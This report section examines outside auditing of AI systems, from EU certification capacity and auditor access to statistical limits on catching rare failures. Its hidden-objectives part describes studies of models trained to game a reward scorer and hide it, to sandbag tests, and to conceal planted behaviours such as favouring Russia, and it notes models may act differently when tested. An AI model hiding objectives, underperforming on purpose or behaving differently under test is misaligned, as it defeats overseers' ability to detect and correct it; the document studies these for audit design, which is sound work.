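Many people already audit AI systems without a licence, usually because a client has hired them. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in or close to this work and interviewed ten leading figures. Almost no survey respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient. The researchers recommended requiring independent audits against clearly defined standards, publishing the main findings, and possibly accrediting auditors. They argued that without such standards, nobody can easily verify a company's claim that its system has been audited.

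Auditors' support for publication and accreditation is more informative than their support for compulsory audits, because they have an obvious reason to want compulsory audits and much less reason to want measures that would expose poor work.

Newer interviews suggest that many of the problems remained. Daniel Schiff, Stephanie Kelley and Javier Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024). The audits focused on bias, privacy and explainability. They seldom led to a public report, and their results were seldom measured. Auditors struggled with unclear regulations and with clients that lacked the data systems needed for an audit. New York's bias auditors reported similar problems with data and publication.

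In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and reviewed 435 tools for auditing AI. Many of the tools help auditors evaluate a system, but far fewer help them discover harms or get anyone to act on the findings.

These interviews show how much private auditors depend on their clients, who decide what the auditors see and who reads the results. A notified body has stronger legal powers, but it also depends on the provider for business.

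### The medical device queue

Critics of compulsory outside review say it would create queues, favour large firms and become a paperwork exercise. Supporters reply that certifiers will hire more people once the law guarantees them customers. The EU has tested both predictions by requiring new certificates for medical devices under its 2017 regulation.

In 2022, about 22,800 certificates under the old rules were still valid, and about 17,100 of them were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. Getting a certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. At that rate, the Commission expected notified bodies to have issued about 7,000 certificates by May 2024, less than a third of the number they were meant to replace. In 2023, lawmakers gave manufacturers that applied in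 time until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

The critics were therefore right about queues, but capacity did grow. About 20 notified bodies had a licence under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021, 36 had one by January 2023, and around 50 had one by 2025. Certifiers responded to demand, but several years too late for the original deadline. Manufacturers were also partly to blame, because many had not applied by late 2022.

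A long wait for certification is harder on small firms, because a start-up with one product has no income during an 18-month wait, while a large company can sell its other products. The delay is also worse for software than for a hip implant, because the provider may have replaced the model before the certificate arrives, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

AI providers will not face the same rush of expiring certificates, because systems already on sale are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption keeps the queue short by leaving older systems unexamined. Relatively few new systems need a notified body under the current rules, but many more would if the Commission moved hiring, credit and education out of self-assessment all at once. Moving one area at a time would give certifiers a chance to catch up.

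Certifiers will hire in advance only if they trust the timetable. A certifier that recruited biometrics experts in time for August 2026 now has to pay them for another sixteen months before the law requires their work.

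## What outside examiners can and cannot detect in an AI system

Even a competent, honest and properly paid examiner will miss some faults, because not every fault leaves traces in the evidence. A missing test log is easy to notice, but it is much harder to find a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, or an aim that a model picked up in training and has learned to conceal. An examiner's findings also depend on how much access the provider allows.

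### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the examiner inspect the model's weights and its internal activity while it processes an input, and train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each alternative answer. "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's records, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

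Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an examiner with black-box access has to guess where the faults are. An examiner with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer. They can also briefly retrain the model to learn whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. An examiner with company records can see which tests the developer ran and concentrate on what it left out. Developers worry that the weights and records could leak, so Casper and colleagues suggest that examiners work on the developer's premises or run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights.

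In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Its answers are direct evidence of its behavior, whereas training documents are only indirect evidence. The same queries also work on competing products built differently and on later versions of the same product. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so the two papers differ mainly in emphasis. How much access an examiner needs depends on the problem.

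| Problem | Check that would reveal it | Access needed | What the check could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing documents | Compare the file with the legal list | Company records | Documents that exist but are wrong |
| False performance figures | Run the same version on fresh cases with known answers | Queries and real outcomes | Poor results at customers whose data differ |
| Unequal error rates | Repeat that test for each group | Queries, outcomes and people's characteristics | Small groups, and groups nobody thought to check |
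| Rare dangerous failures | Run a very large number of tests, or aim tests at likely weak points | Queries; internals and records help with aiming | Failures in situations nobody thought of |
| Hidden objectives | Question the model in varied ways; study its internals and training data | All kinds | Objectives the model conceals well |
| Changes after approval | Compare the version in use with the version assessed | Continuing access to the live system | Changes by customers, or between checks |

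### Documents and performance figures

Missing documents are the easiest problem to find, because Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the provider's file must contain. But a complete file can describe poor tests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct assessment, where the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, where the company runs the tests and the auditor examines the evidence. The researchers were at BABL AI, a firm that audits hiring tools under New York's law. They prefer indirect verification because it costs less when the company already has a testing team, and because an auditor who ran the tests would have to judge their own work. They acknowledge that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping.

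The second argument is reasonable, but it doesn't require the company to do the testing. One outsider could run the tests and another could judge the results, much as the back-checkers in Gujarat measured pollution separately from the auditors. Indirect verification also failed to catch PIP, which passed it with false batch files.

To catch a false performance figure, an examiner has to run the same version of the system on cases the provider hasn't seen. The smaller the exaggeration, the more cases the examiner needs. Suppose our recruitment company claims that its ranking tool is 90% accurate. If the true figure is 80%, 200 new applications should be enough to reject the claim, because the tool would get about 160 right, with a margin of error of five or six percentage points. If the true figure is 88%, the examiner would need roughly 2,000 applications to have a good chance of showing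 that the claim is false.

Outside examiners can get a system's outputs by querying it, but to measure its accuracy they also need the correct answers. The researchers who checked Epic's sepsis model had their own hospital's records of which patients developed sepsis. Nobody has equivalent records for job applicants an employer rejected, because those applicants never did the job.

### A self-certified emotion recogniser

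*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports a self-assessment of an AI system from RIOT, an art installation in which software uses a camera to detect emotion in a visitor's face and a film changes course in response. The assessment used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which works like a long questionnaire about six aspects of trustworthiness. It covered two of them, reliability and fairness.

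Nobody was developing the original software any more, so the researchers rebuilt it. Their copy picked the right one of four emotions 54% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The existing documentation reported little beyond accuracy. Further tests showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% that would indicate pure guessing. The researchers concluded that the model wasn't dependable. The confidence figure may instead have been wrong, since the model was right twice as often as that figure implied. In either case, the problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure alone.

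Answering the fairness questions required results by group, which the researchers couldn't give because the images came with no information about age, sex or race. They used software to estimate these characteristics and found that the images showed mostly white people. They added more photographs, then redesigned and retrained the model. The new version was 68% accurate, although part of the gain may come from the different mix of photographs.

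| Group | Accuracy of the new version |
|---|---|
| Women | 70% |
| Men | 66% |
| White people | Nearly 70% |
| African-American people | 62% |
| People aged 70 and over | 46% |

The researchers passed the system on both aspects. Its accuracy exceeded their 60% threshold, and they judged the gap of about eight points between racial groups acceptable. They had found no more photographs of people over 70, and they excused the poor result for this group because older people were not the installation's main audience, though they said other uses would require a fix. This may be sensible for an interactive film, but it shows how much freedom assessors have when they set the pass mark and decide which groups count. The model's confidence had also risen to 79%, about ten points above its accuracy. The researchers recorded this as an improvement, but an outsider might have called the model overconfident.

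The exercise is good evidence that a sincere self-assessment can improve a product, because the catalogue's questions led directly to better data and a better model. But these researchers weren't trying to sell the system, and they published its worst result. A vendor with the same 46% result could have left the age breakdown out of its marketing material.

The pass did not establish legal compliance, because the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard and working through it doesn't replace the AI Act's own procedure. The law is stricter than the paper's title suggests. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so a company selling this system will need a notified body if the necessary standards or common specifications are still missing when the duties begin.

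### Unequal error rates

An examiner can look for unequal error rates by repeating the accuracy test for each group, if someone has recorded who belongs to which group. New York's impact ratio compares selection rates, so it doesn't require correct answers. Choosing which groups to compare is harder. A tool might treat women fairly on average, and older people too, but treat older women unfairly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, most of which will contain too few people to test.

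Software can do much of this searching. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, finds faults through queries alone. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict which patients would die or become dependent on others. They then made 24 faulty copies, each with one of three kinds of flaw:

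- The copy understated the risk for a particular subgroup of patients, so that a patient whose predicted risk should have been 50% got 27%.
- It reversed the effect of a known risk factor, such as age.
- It added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, for instance of blood pressure.

GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the faulty copies, including all 24 involving a subgroup. All three misses were on the copy with the smallest reversed effect. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

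It also reported many doubtful problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts on models with no planted flaw. A company could therefore face a long list of supposed faults in a sound product, or dismiss a serious fault in a bad one as another false alarm. However, the planted flaw usually came first in the list, and a program could check each report on the model before a person read it.

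Liu and Yang told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of flaw to look for. The flaws were large, and the affected subgroups contained at least 6% of patients. A simple program written to find these kinds of flaw found all 24, so an examiner may not need a language model to find familiar flaws. We don't know how well the program or GPT-6 Astra would detect unfamiliar ones.

Outside examiners can query a model to find out whether it treats a group differently, but they cannot tell from queries alone whether it is right to do so. A model that predicts a lower risk for some patients may be correct, and examiners can check this only with records of what happened to those patients.

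Access to weights hardly helped in this trial. GPT-6 Astra described two of the models about equally well with and without it. This is evidence against a general rule that queries alone are insufficient, but these were small models with 25 inputs each, so examiners can explore them with queries far more thoroughly than they could explore a chatbot that accepts any text.

### Failures too rare to show up

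Suppose a system fails at random in a share p of its uses. Its chance of passing all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An examiner who sees no failure in 1,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. By the same rule, Pieces Technologies would have had to check 300,000 summaries to support its claim about hallucinations.

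Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 uses. The chance that 1,000 tests reveal this at least once is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, so about nine out of ten examiners would report a clean result. With ten million uses a day, the chatbot would give dangerous advice about 1,000 times a day.

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million uses | Chance that the tests would reveal a 1-in-10,000 failure |
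|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 95% |

Whether 1,000 clean tests are enough to clear a chatbot depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that the chatbot is safe until an examiner finds a failure, 1,000 clean tests will usually clear it. If the provider has to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, 1,000 tests are far too few.

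An examiner can find a rare fault much more easily by aiming tests at the right topic. Suppose all of a chatbot's dangerous advice concerns one medicine, which comes up in one conversation in 1,000, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in a tenth of those conversations. The overall failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 30 tests about that medicine have a 96% chance of exposing the fault. The examiner has to know which medicine to ask about. Casper and colleagues' argument for wider access is strongest here, because a log of customer complaints or a gap in the training data could point to the right one. Aimed tests can show that a fault exists, but the examiner would need usage data to estimate how often it happens.

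The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. This assumption may fail because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Casper and colleagues similarly write that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

### Hidden objectives

A model can acquire an aim its developer never intended. Developers often train language models with an automated scorer that rates the models' answers, and a model may learn to get high scores in ways that make its answers worse for users.

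For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams that knew nothing of this objective then had up to three days to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

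Casper and colleagues would predict this result, but it rests on only four teams, and the one with black-box access may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data also contained documents describing the scorer's supposed flaws, a clue that a real developer's data might not offer. In another blind trial that year, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was again insufficient for auditors trying to detect models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

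Trials with human auditors are slow, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

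With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. The model had learned to be discreet in conversation, so this tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text instead. The tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best query tools. One of the internal tools, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22%, partly because models then admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

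Two differences may explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier human trial, in which the teams with access to internals did best. Those teams also had the training data, which Sheshadri and colleagues' agent never saw. The agent also ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to use the tools it had. A stronger agent might do much better. For now, the safest conclusion is that access to internals does little to help an examiner who lacks good tools and the skill to use them.

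The agent's success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest kind of model and 22% with the hardest. Nobody knows which kind a model with a real hidden objective would resemble, so a high success rate on one set of test models could give false confidence.

The agent had also been told that each model had a hidden behaviour. A real examiner doesn't know whether there is one, and has to avoid false alarms. The automated auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) could conclude that there was nothing to find. It correctly reached that conclusion in only 8% to 53% of attempts on an ordinary Llama model with no implanted behaviour, depending on the instructions given to the model. The rate was lowest when the instructions forbade the model to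 deny having a goal. The model then typically gave a made-up one, such as keeping users engaged.

If 5 out of 100 models had a hidden objective, and an auditor flagged 60% of these and half of the others, it would flag about 50 models, only three of them correctly. A regulator could hardly ban a product on such evidence, though the flags might still help human investigators decide where to look. A clean result would also be weak evidence of safety, because the auditor would miss two of the five.

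### Changes after approval

A certificate describes the version that the examiner saw. Providers may retrain an AI system every week, and even without retraining, its performance can change when the population it is used on changes. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease mainly affects older people, so the patients no longer resemble those in the original data. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes how the software explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The provider insists that it is still the same system, while many clinicians want a full reassessment.

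Under the AI Act, the answer depends on whether the change was a "substantial modification". This is a change made after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The overnight retraining might not count if the provider had planned for it. The new fairness rules probably would count if nobody had planned them and they affected accuracy. If the hospital's own engineers made a substantial modification, the hospital would take on a provider's legal duties, perhaps without realising it.

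The route of assessment affects who makes this judgement. A provider with a certificate from a notified body must tell that body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the changes require a new assessment. A provider that assessed itself makes the decision alone, and it has a reason to call a change minor because a new assessment costs money and delays the release.

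Ferrario mainly objects that the Act doesn't define when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. The provider in the example had sold licences to twelve hospitals and clinics. If each adjusts its copy, a good test result at one may be little evidence of how the others perform, as with Epic's sepsis model after 2022. Ferrario suggests treating two copies as the same only if they have the same function, make the same commitments on, for example, accuracy and fairness, and meet them equally well. This test would make disputes easier to settle. But it requires someone to combine accuracy, fairness and the rest into one overall level, and a provider that chose the weights could make almost any two copies look equal.

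Updates also increase the testing needed to rule out rare failures. A provider that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If it updates the system every week and can't show that the old results still apply, it needs about 1.5 million a year. That may be feasible when a program can mark the answers, but not when a doctor has to read each one.

### Graded assurance for frontier developers

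Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. The non-profit campaigns for outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

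| Level | Length and rough cost | Possible from | Should catch | Could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Now | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
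| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 | Most concealment by the company | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The dates and costs are estimates from January 2026, and the last two dates assume heavy investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 for the leaders. A level 1 audit would cost about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, but at least 6% for a recruitment company with revenue of $5 million. The scheme would therefore need a much cheaper version before it could help with ordinary hiring tools. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a market in audits, but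 they have been frank about the limits of the lower levels, which are the ones they could sell today.

Level 2 would work well against false performance figures, because the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model on sale is the one being examined. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor, in line with the evidence from Gujarat.

An audit at level 1 could still miss rare failures. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 1 conclusion, auditors found "no evidence" in three weeks that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. To judge how much weight that finding deserves, a reader would have to know how many attempts the auditors made and what kind.

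The levels mostly measure how far an auditor can rule out deception by the company, rather than by its model. An honest developer could pass at level 4 and still not know that its model had a hidden objective. Level 3 includes thorough study of the model's internals, but the tools for this gave mixed results in Sheshadri and colleagues' trial. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that unknown weaknesses in methods for controlling a model's aims would remain at that level. An advertisement that said only "audited to the highest level" could therefore mislead buyers even if every auditor had done their job.

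Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" to deal with ageing certificates. Each certificate would list what it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would become invalid or drop to a lower level when those changed. This is stricter than the AI Act, under which a provider that assessed itself decides whether a change matters. But Brundage and colleagues concede that experts haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates.

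A newer proposal would keep examiners inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reports that chief executives of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear rules for raising an alarm. It also says that most outside evaluators so far have had no access to developers' live internal systems. An evaluator who stays at the company should notice changes that an annual visitor would miss, but might also come to see things as the staff do. Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, could resemble any of these models, depending on how much access the auditors get.

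Wider access also gives examiners far more to read. METR investigated the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, in which the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, as Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. METR's small team had to use AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 doing so, about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire level 1 audit to cost. METR warned that the AI was often unreliable. Examiners could measure its reliability by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the AI finds, much as Liu and Yang did with flaws in their stroke models.
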